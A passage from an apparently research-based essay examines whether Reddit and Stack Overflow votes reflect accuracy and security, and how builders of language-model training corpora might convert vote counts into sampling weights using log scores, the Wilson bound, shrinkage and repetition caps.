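The predictions were weak, with an average correlation of 0.22, so wording explained about 5% of the variation in votes. But they matched readers' opinions better than the votes did. The team had ten paid workers label each of 171 posts good or bad from the text alone. The model's predictions explained 25% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 12% for the real votes. A model trained on many votes averages out much of the luck that affects any one post.

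The gap was largest for people whose earlier posts had been poorly received. On CNN, their next posts in the same thread received a share of upvotes that was, on average, 48 percentage points lower than the wording predicted. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that voters were judging the person. But someone who has just posted an unpopular opinion usually goes on to defend it, and a model that uses only word pairs may not detect that the opinion is the same. The gap was much smaller in other threads, which fits either explanation. The researchers point out that a better text model would shrink the gap, because it measures everything that affected the votes and that the model could not capture, including whether the post was true.

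Jaech and colleagues made the comparison fairer by ranking comments against their neighbours. They took ten consecutive comments posted within a short time in one thread and had a model pick the one that would end up with the most points. The table gives the percentage of correct picks. Guessing does better than 10% because of ties. The last column shows the results when the model uses the wording and the author's record as well as the timing and thread structure. Subreddits are listed in order of how much this helped, starting with the largest gain.

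| Subreddit | Guessing | Timing and thread structure | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 19.4 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| AskScience | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| AskWomen | 17.6 | 24.9 | 28.0 |
| Politics | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| WorldNews | 15.4 | 24.5 | 23.3 |
| AskMen | 18.2 | 31.4 | 29.1 |

Even among comments posted almost together, timing and thread structure predicted scores better than guessing in every subreddit, and the extra features made the predictions worse in two of them. Text was more useful for identifying unpopular comments. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the models distinguished comments with positive scores from those with negative scores 79.6% of the time on average, but distinguished high scores from middling ones only 61.7% of the time. In AskScience, however, the models did worse than chance at separating positive from negative scores,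 perhaps because right and wrong answers look much the same there.

Language models have improved greatly since 2015, but vote prediction has improved less. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 75,000 comments posted in 15 subreddits in 2016 and early 2017. Half came from the top 5% by score in their subreddit and half from below the 70th percentile. Models had to tell the two groups apart. *VASTU* reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5.

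ModernBERT, a fairly small text classifier, achieved the best result, 0.74, when the team trained it separately on each subreddit and supplied it with measurements of tone and style. Training it on all 15 subreddits at once gave 0.73. Large chatbots that received only instructions did much worse. GPT-4o scored 0.62 at best, even when given the comment being answered and a description of the subreddit. With simpler instructions, such models rejected more than 80% of the comments that voters had favoured. GPT-4o often misjudged short, jokey or sweary comments as poor. The newest chatbot tested was GPT-5-mini, and current models might do better.

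A score of 0.74 also slightly overstates how well the models do, because the benchmark leaves out every comment between the 70th and 95th percentiles. Those comments are hard to classify, and a builder whose cut-off falls among them has to classify them too. ModernBERT scored 0.79 when the team counted only the top 1% as high, and 0.70 when it counted the top 10%.

### Whether the remainder is information or noise

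Text therefore predicts votes better than chance but leaves most of the differences between comments unexplained. One could write the score as

$$r=g(x)+k+c+\varepsilon$$

where *g*(*x*) is the part that a good model can predict from the text, *k* is what voters know or feel about the comment that the model can't read off the page, *c* is the effect of circumstances such as timing, position and fame, and *ε* is chance. Only *k* could justify the trouble of using votes, and only to the extent that it reflects knowledge and not taste.

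Some of what looks like *k* is actually missing context. In the VASTU tests, Gemma 3, a small language model the team had trained on the task, improved from 0.65 to 0.71 when its input also included the subreddit's description and the parent comment. Nearly all of the gain came from the parent comment. A corpus like Dolma, which stores every comment as a separate document, separates comments from that context and so makes votes look more informative than they would with it.

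Repeating the vote would help to isolate *c* and *ε*. Two groups of readers could vote on the same comments in shuffled order, with scores and names hidden. Any agreement between the groups beyond what the text predicts would have to come from *k*. A game called GuessTheKarma came close to this with 400 pairs of images. Players chose the image they preferred without seeing any votes, and Dev and colleagues found that the images' Reddit scores predicted those choices poorly. People may judge repair tips more consistently than images, but we shouldn't assume that they do.

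Agreement between readers would not show that they were right, since two groups can share a misconception. To test that, a builder needs outside reviewers who haven't seen the scores to check each comment's accuracy. The builder would then compare comments that had similar timing and position and that a strong text model rates equally. If the ones with more votes are correct more often, the votes contain knowledge that the model lacks. The workers in Cheng's experiment could not provide this check because they saw only the text. Programming is probably the easiest subject to test, since someone can run the code.

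## Whether high scores mean accurate answers

Code that works when run can still be dangerous. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared the scores of Java answers on Stack Overflow with the security of their code.

They began with 25,855 pieces of code that appeared to use Java's security libraries and narrowed them to 8,690 that had a near-copy elsewhere on the site. They checked each piece by hand against a list of known mistakes, such as encrypting with the outdated DES cipher or writing a secret key into the program, and counted an answer as insecure if it contained even one insecure piece. Most of the code had nothing to do with security. The rest came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones. Because the sample contains only code that people had posted more than once, its 45% rate of insecure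 answers may not hold for the rest of the site.

### Insecure code with high scores

The insecure answers averaged 14 points and the secure ones 5, but this doesn't show that voters prefer insecure code, because a few very popular answers can raise an average that much. For example, nine answers with 2 points and one with 122 also average 14. When Fischer and colleagues compared the answers by rank, which limits the influence of a few huge scores, they found no sign of a difference (p = 0.97). The insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had more time to collect votes, and their threads had about twice as many views. It is safer to conclude that scores were useless for telling secure answers from insecure ones.

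Of the 536 accepted answers in the sample, 239 (again 45%) were insecure. The Allen Institute's filter for OLMo 2 required an accepted answer, but in this sample that requirement would have left the proportion of insecure code almost unchanged.

In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) reran an earlier study on newer data and got a similar result for C, C++ and Android code. An automatic detector flagged 7.72% of accepted answers as insecure and 6.61% of the others. But when two researchers checked samples of the flagged posts by hand, only 11% were insecure, so the result is weak support.

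Insecure code can earn votes by getting rid of an error. For example, a programmer's Android app might fail to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, the file that proves the server's identity. Someone posts a few lines that make the app accept any certificate. The error disappears, so the programmer accepts the answer, and others with the same error upvote it. The app seems to work normally, but it now can't tell the real server from an impostor, so whoever runs the wifi in a café could read its users' passwords.

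Fischer and colleagues found 32 near-copies of code like this, and askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in a real product, six had a comment about the weakness, and the other 25 had no warning. Of all the answers about secure connections, 70% were insecure.

The standard may be unfair to the voters, since the programmer wanted the error gone and by that measure the answer was correct. In another case, an author with 27,700 reputation points answered two people who had asked about two modes of the same cipher. Each got working code for the mode they wanted, but one mode is insecure and the author didn't mention it. Scores may be a decent guide to whether code runs, which Fischer and colleagues did not measure, but no guide to whether it is safe. This is only partly reassuring for a corpus builder, because a model trained on the answer gets the code without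 any indication of which standard the voters had in mind.

### Answers that go out of date

Some of the insecure answers gave advice that was ordinary at the time. Six of the 17 from 2008 and 2009 used MD5, a function for producing digital fingerprints. The Flame malware exploited MD5 in 2012, but the number of new answers using it did not peak until 2014.

Votes make the problem of outdated answers worse because a score is a running total and few people return to withdraw an upvote. If an answer gains 20 points a year for six years and then a software update breaks it, a correct replacement gaining points at the same rate needs six years to match its score, even if nobody upvotes the old answer again.

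Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked for obsolete answers by searching the comments beneath them for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated". They found 52,177 candidates. Judging by a sample they checked by hand, about three quarters of these were obsolete. In 58.4% of cases the comment arrived within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer had probably been obsolete from the start. That figure may be too high for obsolete answers in general, because people read new answers most closely on the first day and the method misses answers that become obsolete without anyone saying so in a comment.

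Users updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers after a complaint, and the average wait for a reaction was 118 days. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the obsolete answers, and Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker accepted a different answer after the complaint. Authors and editors updated accepted answers slightly more often than others, perhaps because more people read them.

A post's age therefore matters when a dataset builder interprets its score, though it should matter little for a stable subject such as long division. Answers about Android and the programming tool Node.js were especially likely to become outdated.

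### Reputation points and expertise

Author reputation averages over years of posts, but in the Java sample it was only a weak guide to whether an answer was secure. People who posted secure answers had an average of 18,654 points, against 14,678 for those who posted insecure ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who posted the secure answer would have the higher reputation only about 53 or 54 times in 100. Fischer and colleagues concluded that readers cannot rely on reputation to find secure answers.

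Their figures for "trusted users", members with at least 20,000 points, are a little more encouraging, though about a third of these users' answers were still insecure. The results section gives 71 out of 208, or 34%, and the abstract gives the same percentage, but the introduction gives 26 out of 72, or 36%, without explaining the difference. By the larger count, 47% of everyone else's answers were insecure. So a very high reputation did improve the odds of a secure answer, unless a few prolific and careful users account for the whole difference.

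Jallow and Bugiel found that Python programmers with high reputations were as likely as others to post insecure code, and that for C and C++ the effect of reputation was extremely small.

People can collect reputation points on Stack Overflow without showing much expertise. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues (2021) traced the points of 93,053 members who each had at least 1,000. Of these members, 78.5% had earned most of their points from upvotes on answers, but 13.8% had earned most of theirs from upvotes on questions. One member had earned 89% of their 38,202 points from a single popular question. An upvote on a question was worth 5 points at the time of the study and is worth 10 now, so asking questions probably accounts for a larger share of reputation today.

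Points are also spread unevenly across a member's answers. For the median member, 35% of answers had earned nothing, while the highest-scoring answer supplied 12% of the member's entire reputation and the top five supplied 29%. One lucky answer can therefore make an average contributor look distinguished. Wang and colleagues propose a measure for answers that works like the k-index Jaech and colleagues used for Reddit comments. It reduces the effect of one lucky answer, but it is still based on votes, so it can't identify an author who is popular and regularly wrong.

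Up to about 40,000 points, members with more points also tended to have earned a larger share of them by answering, which fits the result for trusted users. If reputation is useful at all, the difference between 2,000 and 20,000 points is probably more informative than the difference between 200 and 2,000.

A high reputation may reflect real expertise in a different subject from the one a user is posting about. *Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow* (2019) examines Android questions that drew links to the official documentation. The people who asked them had a median reputation of 1,063.5, compared with 86 for those who asked the study's other questions. Many of them were new to Android but experienced in something else, often iPhone programming. Fischer and colleagues also describe an Android expert with 17,700 points who had posted nine insecure pieces of code, apparently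 without realising it. Weighting posts by site-wide points would give this expert's security advice as much weight as their Android advice.

### Fact-checked news on Reddit

The best-known evidence in favour of votes comes from political news. In *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, Bond and Garrett (2023) found that posts fact-checkers rated true had an average score of 3,510, compared with 1,770 for posts rated false.

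Bond and Garrett searched all Reddit posts and comments from 2016 to 2018 for comments that replied directly to a post and linked to one of three fact-checkers, PolitiFact, Snopes or the *Washington Post*. If the fact-checker had rated the claim false, they labelled the post false without checking it themselves. This gave them 10,308 posts that linked to news stories. The labels are approximate, because a commenter may have been correcting something the poster wrote about an accurate article.

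The method also selects an unusual set of posts. People rarely fact-check stories that are obviously true or absurd, so the sample consists mostly of plausible, disputed claims. Users may also have different reasons for linking to the two kinds of verdict. If people correct false stories wherever they see them but confirm true stories only during big arguments, the true posts in the sample would have higher scores even if voters had no idea which stories were true. The timing makes this somewhat plausible, since the median false post got its first fact-check after 64 minutes and the median true post after 117.

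Differences between subreddits could have a similar effect. In the wider data, 61.6% of r/conspiracy threads were about stories rated false. If false stories tend to appear in smaller subreddits than true ones, they will have lower scores simply because fewer people see them.

Reddit doesn't publish when each vote was cast, so Bond and Garrett could not tell whether the votes came before or after the fact-check. Voters may have spotted the false stories for themselves, or they may have read the correction and decided not to upvote. Reddit does publish comment times, and these show that discussion of false stories sped up until someone posted a fact-check, then slowed faster than discussion of true ones. This suggests that the fact-check itself had an effect.

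Bond and Garrett also collected 18,073 threads that linked to the same news stories but had no fact-check. In these threads, true stories averaged 61 comments and false ones 87, a difference that was not statistically significant. In threads with a fact-check, true stories averaged 930 comments and false ones 582. These are counts of comments, not votes, but they give little reason to think that Reddit users could recognise the false stories without a fact-check.

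The studies of Java code and political news disagree less than their averages suggest. Insecure Java answers have higher average scores than secure ones, but the ranks show no relationship between score and security. On Reddit, true stories score higher on average than false ones, but the corresponding gap in discussion nearly disappears where nobody has posted a fact-check.

Moderator removals were no better a guide to truth. Moderators removed posts more often when a fact-check appeared beneath them, whether the story was true or false.

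### Medical advice

Medicine has clearer outside standards than politics, but there is less evidence on votes. In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 300 posts in which Reddit users shared a photograph of a skin problem and asked what it was. For each post, three dermatologists graded the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis.

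The top comments averaged 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy. In 31% of cases, the comment named a condition that none of the three dermatologists had suggested, though the dermatologists agreed with one another on only 52.3% of the photographs. They also saw the comment while making their own diagnosis, which may have pulled their opinions towards it. A more important limitation is that nobody graded the comments with few votes, so the top comments may have been much better than the rest or no better.

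*Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016) compares threads on Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Reddit received the highest quality rating 33 times, more than the other two sites combined, but it also received 7 of the 11 lowest ratings. The ratings are not linked to votes, but they show that a health forum can contain both very good and very bad advice, which is when a reliable score would be most useful.

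### When votes track accuracy

What a voter could have found out before voting seems to matter more than the site or the subject. Suppose that a share *t* of readers try an answer out, and that if it is wrong, the error shows with probability *f*. Of the readers for whom the answer seems to work, a share *h* upvote it. Of those who see it fail, a share *m* downvote it. Everyone else votes on appearance, and so treats right and wrong answers alike. Then a right answer gains more net votes per reader than an equally attractive wrong one, and the difference is

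$$t\,f\,(h+m)$$

Because *t* and *f* multiply the rest, the advantage disappears if either is close to zero. Suppose there are 1,000 readers, 30% of them try the answer, *h* is 10% and *m* is 5%. If nine errors in ten show, the right answer ends up about 40 points ahead. If only one in a hundred shows, as might happen with the code that accepts every certificate, the lead is less than half a point, which early posting or a little herding would easily outweigh.

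Readers differ in what they can test. A programmer can run a suggested fix within a minute. People on a dermatology forum can't examine the patient, and most people who vote on a news story will not look up the evidence. A link to a fact-check makes testing much easier, which may be why the gap on Reddit appeared mainly in threads that had one.

For votes to catch an error, the error must also show before people vote. The accepted answer about the dripping tap gave the wrong cause, but its repair stopped the drip, so anyone who tried it had good reason to upvote the answer, including its explanation. The new cartridge would fail only months later, when few people would remember the thread. An illness that clears up without treatment also makes a useless remedy seem to work. In the study of health forums, chickenpox threads received 8 of the 11 lowest ratings. One possible reason is that chickenpox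 usually passes whatever people do, whereas people with diabetes can measure their blood sugar to see whether a treatment works.

Finally, people who notice an error need a reason to act on it. Stack Overflow slightly discourages downvoting, since members need 125 points to downvote anything and lose a point for downvoting an answer. Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009) suggests that downvotes are probably much rarer there than on Reddit, where voters lose nothing by downvoting. Losing a point may deter people from downvoting out of spite, but it also means that a low score on Stack Overflow is more likely to come from a lack of votes than from downvotes by people who found an error. The two dermatology subreddits go further by asking users in their rules not to report "well-intended but incorrect advice", so a comment that survives moderation there may still be wrong.

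Correcting a mistake also requires someone who can recognize it. Jallow and Bugiel followed 687 pieces of cryptographic code, from both questions and answers, that other researchers had labelled insecure in 2016. By September 2023, only nine had become secure. Jallow and Bugiel suspect that few members have the expertise to notice such mistakes or fix them.

When someone notices a mistake, the correction often stays in the comments. Jallow and Bugiel used a program that recognises remarks about security and found such comments on 3.1 million Stack Overflow posts. Only about 3% of those posts also had an edit whose description mentioned security, though the real figure is probably higher because many edits have no description. A corpus that keeps questions and answers but leaves out the comments will often contain the mistake, with its full score, but not the warning that appeared directly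 below it on the site.

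## Turning votes into a training weight

If a forum's votes track accuracy well enough to be worth using, the model's builder has to turn each post's upvotes and downvotes into a weight, which determines how often the post appears in training.

Suppose a question about a slow kitchen drain has three answers. Answer A recommends baking soda and vinegar, which mostly neutralise each other, and has 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes. Answer B explains how to unscrew and clean the trap under the sink, and has 9 upvotes and no downvotes. Answer C recommends a brand of drain cleaner, and has 3 upvotes and no downvotes. Their scores are 30, 9 and 3, so Dolma's threshold of 3 keeps all three and gives them equal weight. If the builder used the score as the weight, training would draw A ten times as often as C.

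### Making scores comparable

A factor of ten is hard to justify when much of the gap may come from A's larger audience. One remedy is to weight by a logarithm, such as log(1 + *S*) for a score *S* of zero or more. Going from 0 to 9 points then adds as much weight as going from 9 to 99, and training draws A only about 2.5 times as often as C. The logarithm also limits the effect of herding, which distorts high scores most. A comment with 2,000 points gets only 1.4 times the weight of one with 200.

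Reddit's "hot" ranking uses a logarithm. According to mitodl's *Sorting*, notes by developers working with a copy of Reddit's code, a post needs ten times the net votes to rank equally with one 12.5 hours newer. This age penalty suits readers who want fresh posts, but a corpus builder has no reason to copy it.

Thirty points may be ordinary in a subreddit with 20 million subscribers and remarkable in a subreddit with 2,000. The builder can allow for this by measuring each score against others from the same community:

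$$r=\frac{\log(1+S)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the community's average log score and *σ* is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A rating of 1 then means one standard deviation above average, whatever the size of the forum. Percentiles within each community do a similar job and are less sensitive to a few huge scores.

The builder could also compare answers only with others in the same thread. That removes the effect of the question's popularity, but it gives the best answer in a bad thread the same rating as the best answer in a good one. Many threads have only two or three answers, too few for a useful average.

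### Correcting for exposure and age

Neither comparison accounts for the possibility that far more people saw A than C. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009), an essay for web programmers, suggests dividing upvotes by views, because a reader's decision not to vote also provides information about the item. If 2,000 people read A, 150 read B and 30 read C, the upvote rates are 2% for A, 6% for B and 10% for C. This reverses the order, although three votes from 30 readers are weak evidence.

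Builders rarely have the view counts for individual posts that this correction requires. Stack Exchange counts views only for the whole question page, and Reddit's public records omit them. Builders can approximate the correction by comparing each answer with others posted at a similar point in threads of similar size. This removes some of the advantage of posting early, but it doesn't account for where on the page an answer appeared.

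Age is a separate problem on sites where votes accumulate for years. Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, proposes letting old votes fade. Each new upvote changes the running total by the rule

$$U_{\text{new}}=U_{\text{old}}\times 2^{-t/H}+1$$

where *t* is the time since the last upvote and *H* is the half-life, the time it takes a vote to lose half its influence. With a half-life of one year, a correct answer would need about one year, not six, to overtake an equally popular answer that a software update broke after six years. But fading requires the date of each vote, which Stack Exchange publishes and Reddit doesn't. It also penalises old answers about long division, which are as good as ever.

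### The Wilson bound

Eighty per cent of the votes on A were upvotes, compared with 100% for both B and C. Ranking by that percentage would put C, with its three votes, level with B and ahead of A. Miller's 2009 essay recommends a formula that Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927, which lowers the percentage when there are few votes behind it. If *n* people voted and a share *p* of them voted up, the Wilson lower bound is

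$$L=\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula treats the people who voted as a random sample of everyone who might have. *L* is roughly the lowest share of upvotes in that larger group that would still be compatible with the sample, and the true share should fall below it only about one time in forty.

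For A, *n* is 50 and *p* is 0.8. The numerator is 0.8 + 0.038 − 0.117, or 0.721, and the denominator is 1.077, so the bound is 0.67. With no downvotes, the formula simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which gives 0.70 for B and 0.44 for C. B therefore ranks slightly above A, but a single downvote would lower its bound to 0.60 and put it back below A.

The bound needs upvotes and downvotes separately, and many sites don't supply both. Stack Exchange's data dump lists each vote with its type. The news-site comments that Cheng and colleagues studied also came with both counts. Reddit gives a score and a rounded percentage of upvotes for each submission, from which a builder can recover the counts approximately, since

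$$n=\frac{S}{2p-1}$$

A submission with 30 points and 80% upvotes must have had about 50 votes, 40 up and 10 down. This calculation becomes unreliable near 50% upvotes, where a small rounding error in the percentage greatly changes the estimated total.

For Reddit comments, the public record has only the score, so the builder can't calculate the bound. A score of 30 could come from 30 upvotes and no downvotes, with a bound of 0.89, or from 130 upvotes and 100 downvotes, with a bound of 0.50. On platforms that have likes but no downvotes, *p* is always 1, so the bound depends only on the number of likes and approaches 1 as they increase.

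Reddit adopted the bound in 2009 for its "best" ordering of comments. In an explanation quoted by Stack Overflow, Randall Munroe, who draws *xkcd*, pointed out that if the system ranks a comment with few votes too high, more people see it and their votes soon bring it down. A training corpus lacks this correction because the builder copies the counts only once, so a lucky run of early votes keeps its effect throughout training.

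Even on a live site, people disagree about how well the ordering works. When the forum LessWrong adopted it, the announcement, *New best comment sorting system*, predicted that good late comments would become much more visible. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that early comments still tend to stay at the top. Both could be right, since the bound helps a late comment with nine upvotes but not one that nobody has read.

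Stack Overflow considered the same formula but doubted that it would be as useful there. Few of its questions have more than 30 answers, its members vote less than Reddit's, and readers might be confused to see a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one. Confusing readers isn't a concern when weighting a corpus, but the low volume of votes is.

### What to assume about a post with few votes

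The bound gives C a low rating because C has few votes, even though everyone who voted liked it. That is sensible for a list of top-rated items, where a bad item near the top annoys readers, but less clearly so for training data. More than half of Reddit comments have only the author's own point, and counting that point as a vote would give them a bound of 0.21. A rule that gives them all very little weight mostly penalises comments for being posted late.

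Shrinkage, the alternative, assumes that an answer is average for its community until votes show otherwise. The builder adds *m* imaginary votes to each answer, split in the community's usual proportion *q*, and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{U+mq}{U+D+m}$$

where *U* and *D* are the upvotes and downvotes. If 80% of the community's votes are upvotes and *m* is 10, A gets 0.80, B gets 0.89 and C gets 0.85. C now ranks above A, because its three upvotes lift it slightly above the average, while A's 50 votes happen to be exactly average.

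In a later essay, Miller calls the Wilson bound a "hack" and treats the choice as a question of risk, in which the builder decides how many times worse it is to rate an answer too high than too low. At five times worse, the value Miller suggests, and with no prior knowledge of the community, A, B and C get ratings of 0.73, 0.84 and 0.64. If the two mistakes are equally bad, they get 0.79, 0.93 and 0.84, and C overtakes A again. The order of A and C therefore depends on how much more the builder thinks overrating harms the model than underrating does. Caution about answers with few votes seems right for medicine. For obscure subjects, where even good answers get few votes, shrinkage probably loses less good text.

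The imaginary votes can also account for author reputation. Miller suggests giving an item a head start when its creator's identity is a good predictor of its rating. The evidence from Stack Overflow gives little reason to make this head start large, and because gold badges already attract votes, a large one would count the author's reputation twice.

### From ratings to sampling probabilities

A rating still has to become a probability. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, tested a rule for this with ratings based on text instead of votes. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. A smaller model learned from these comparisons to rate single documents. The team then rated a corpus of 260 billion tokens and drew 30 billion of them, giving document *i*,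 with rating *s<sub>i</sub>*, the probability

$$p(d_i)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature *τ* controls how strongly ratings affect which documents are drawn. When *τ* is near zero, the rule takes only the top-rated documents, and when it is very high, the rule draws documents evenly. In between, a document rated *τ* higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.

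The theoretical justification for the exponential form is that it gives the highest average rating possible for a given departure from the original mixture, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Wettig and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards a model for responses people prefer, involves the same trade-off.

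With the Wilson bounds as ratings and a temperature of 0.2, the rule gives A, B and C weights of 1.21, 1.41 and 0.38, after scaling them to average 1. A weight of 1.41 means one copy of B and a 41% chance of a second. (QuRating itself drew each document at most once.)

The right temperature depends on how spread out the ratings are. Wettig and colleagues scaled their ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and got their best results at a temperature of 2. If the bounds on a forum had a standard deviation of 0.2, the equivalent temperature would be 0.4, and the three weights would move closer together, to 1.14, 1.23 and 0.64.

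Taking only the top-rated documents did worse overall than sampling at that gentler temperature. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests for models with 1.3 billion parameters. A model trained on randomly chosen documents averaged 44.9.

| Quality rated | Top-rated only | Sampled, *τ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
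| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |

Even for educational value, where the averages tie, the model trained on top-rated documents was much worse at predicting unseen text. Wettig and colleagues suggest that the best-rated documents don't cover the full range of text. Each top-only selection did well on some tests but fell below random selection on at least one. Selecting by votes could narrow the range of text further, because the highest-scoring comments on Reddit come disproportionately from a few huge forums.

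A builder could also set weights by measurement instead of a formula. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, grouped documents by how many duplicates they had on the web, measured the share of each group that its quality filters removed, and based the group's weight on that share. For votes, the builder could have experts grade a sample of answers from each band of scores and give more weight to the bands with more correct answers. In the Java sample that Fischer and colleagues studied, where scores had no relation to security, every band would get about the same weight.

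### How many copies are too many

At a temperature of 0.2, a comment with a bound of 0.95 comes up about 40 times as often as a comment with only its author's vote. The builder therefore needs to cap repetition, which depends on the size of the mix and the amount of unique text available as well as the weight. *InfoLaw* (2026), a study of how quality and repetition together affect training, calculates repetition by dividing the tokens a group of documents must supply by the unique tokens it has. If a builder gives 1% of a trillion-token mix, or 10 billion tokens, to a forum's best answers, and those answers contain 2 billion unique tokens, the model trains on each answer five times.

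*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how much such repeats contribute. On one collection of web text, a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The models had at most 2 billion parameters and were trained without weight decay, a common technique that makes repetition less harmful.

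Spreading repeats across many texts also worked better than concentrating them on a few. Chai and Xiong trained one model with half its tokens drawn from texts it saw twice, and another with a third of its tokens drawn from texts it saw four times. The total number of repeats was the same, but the second model was slightly worse at predicting unseen text. This is evidence against very steep vote weights, which give most of the repeats to a few popular posts.

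Developers cap repetition at quite different levels. *Olmo 3* allows seven copies, a limit chosen by experiment. *Beam Model Technical Report* kept the top 45% of its English web text and repeated the best of it only about twice, which was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than drawing evenly from the same text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeating mathematics text did fairly little harm, while results for Wikipedia text got sharply worse beyond two copies, so a single cap for every forum is probably a mistake.

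A small forum may not have enough highly rated text to fill its share of the mix. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when good text was scarce, loosening the quality filter worked better than repeating the best text. A stricter filter worked better when text was plentiful. This suggests lowering the vote threshold before repeating top-rated posts.

### Combining votes with scores based on text

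Most builders who use votes will also have text classifiers, so they need a way to combine the scores. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a better method than averaging them. They started with 25 scores for each document, from word counts to ratings of reasoning and educational value. In each of 256 trials, they gave the scores random weights, selected the documents with the highest weighted totals, trained a tiny model on them, and measured how well it predicted held-out text. They then fitted a regression that predicted this result from the weights, and used it to find the weights with the best predicted result.

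A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting selection averaged 47.0% on the team's tests, compared with 43.8% for random selection and 46.2% for QuRating's educational value alone. Weighting all 25 scores equally gave 44.7%, while weighting 11 of them equally gave 45.5%. Averaging votes into an existing quality score could therefore make that score worse. Zhuang and colleagues kept only the top-ranked documents, so their result doesn't show whether sampling would have done better.

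None of the 25 scores used votes, but a builder could add a vote rating as a twenty-sixth and give pages without votes an average value. This would take little compute, because votes need only arithmetic, whereas running the text raters took about 1.4 times the compute needed to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The weight that the regression gave to votes would also be a rough test of whether they add information beyond what is in the text. But that weight would reflect whether votes help a model predict the held-out text, so if that text repeats popular mistakes, votes for those mistakes will look useful.

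### Twenty bought upvotes

Suppose the maker of the drain cleaner buys 20 upvotes for C. C then has 23 upvotes and no downvotes, and its bound rises from 0.44 to 0.86, the highest of the three. The table compares the weights before and after the purchase under four rules, with each set of weights scaled to average 1.

| Rule | A, B, C before | A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3 points | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
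| Score | 2.14, 0.64, 0.21 | 1.45, 0.44, 1.11 |
| log(1 + score) | 1.45, 0.97, 0.58 | 1.16, 0.77, 1.07 |
| Wilson bound, *τ* = 0.2 | 1.21, 1.41, 0.38 | 0.64, 0.74, 1.62 |

The bound is the most careful statistical rule, but it does worst against bought votes. Those votes are unanimous, which raises the bound, so five are enough to lift C above A. If the weight depended on score alone, the company would have to buy 28. Under the threshold, buying votes for C changes nothing because C had already passed. Someone could still get a worthless answer into the corpus by buying a few votes, but that answer would never get more weight than any other.

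The statistics can correct errors from small vote counts and, if the builder has view counts, from unequal exposure. They assume that each vote is one person's independent opinion. Herding violates that assumption. If A's 50 votes carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, its bound would be 0.61 instead of 0.67. Bought votes violate it completely, and detecting them requires other evidence, such as which accounts voted and when.

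Honest, independent voters can still share a mistake, and more votes then make the problem worse. If ten times as many people had voted on A in the same proportions, its bound would be 0.76 and it would overtake B, but baking soda and vinegar would be no better at clearing the drain. Knowing whether people who usually disagree with each other upvoted A would help a little, though they may all have grown up with the same household tip.

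## What happened to models trained on text chosen by popularity

Every rule for turning votes into weights relies on the assumption that popular text makes better training data. The clearest test would be to train two identical models on the same number of tokens from a forum, one on posts sampled by score and the other on posts sampled at random. The closest experiments use other measures of popularity, such as stars on software projects, links between websites and likes on tweets, and in most of them selecting by popularity worked poorly.

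### Code from starred projects

Several builders of code datasets have kept only projects that GitHub users had starred, assuming that popular software is well written. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SantaCoder* on 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript. They trained one model with 1.1 billion parameters on all of it and an identical model on files from projects with at least 5 stars. Three other models each used a different filter. The first filter dropped files with too few or too many comments, the second removed near-copies more aggressively, and the third dropped files with unusually few characters per token. They trained every model on 118 billion tokens.

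The models wrote short functions from descriptions, and the researchers ran hidden tests on the results to estimate pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works. The model trained on starred code scored 3 to 6 points lower than the base model in all three languages. In a second test, the researchers hid one line of a working function and checked whether the model reproduced it exactly. The table shows the share of lines reproduced.

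| Filter | Text removed | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 5 or more stars | 69% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Comments | 20% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Near-copies | 20% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Characters per token | 5% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

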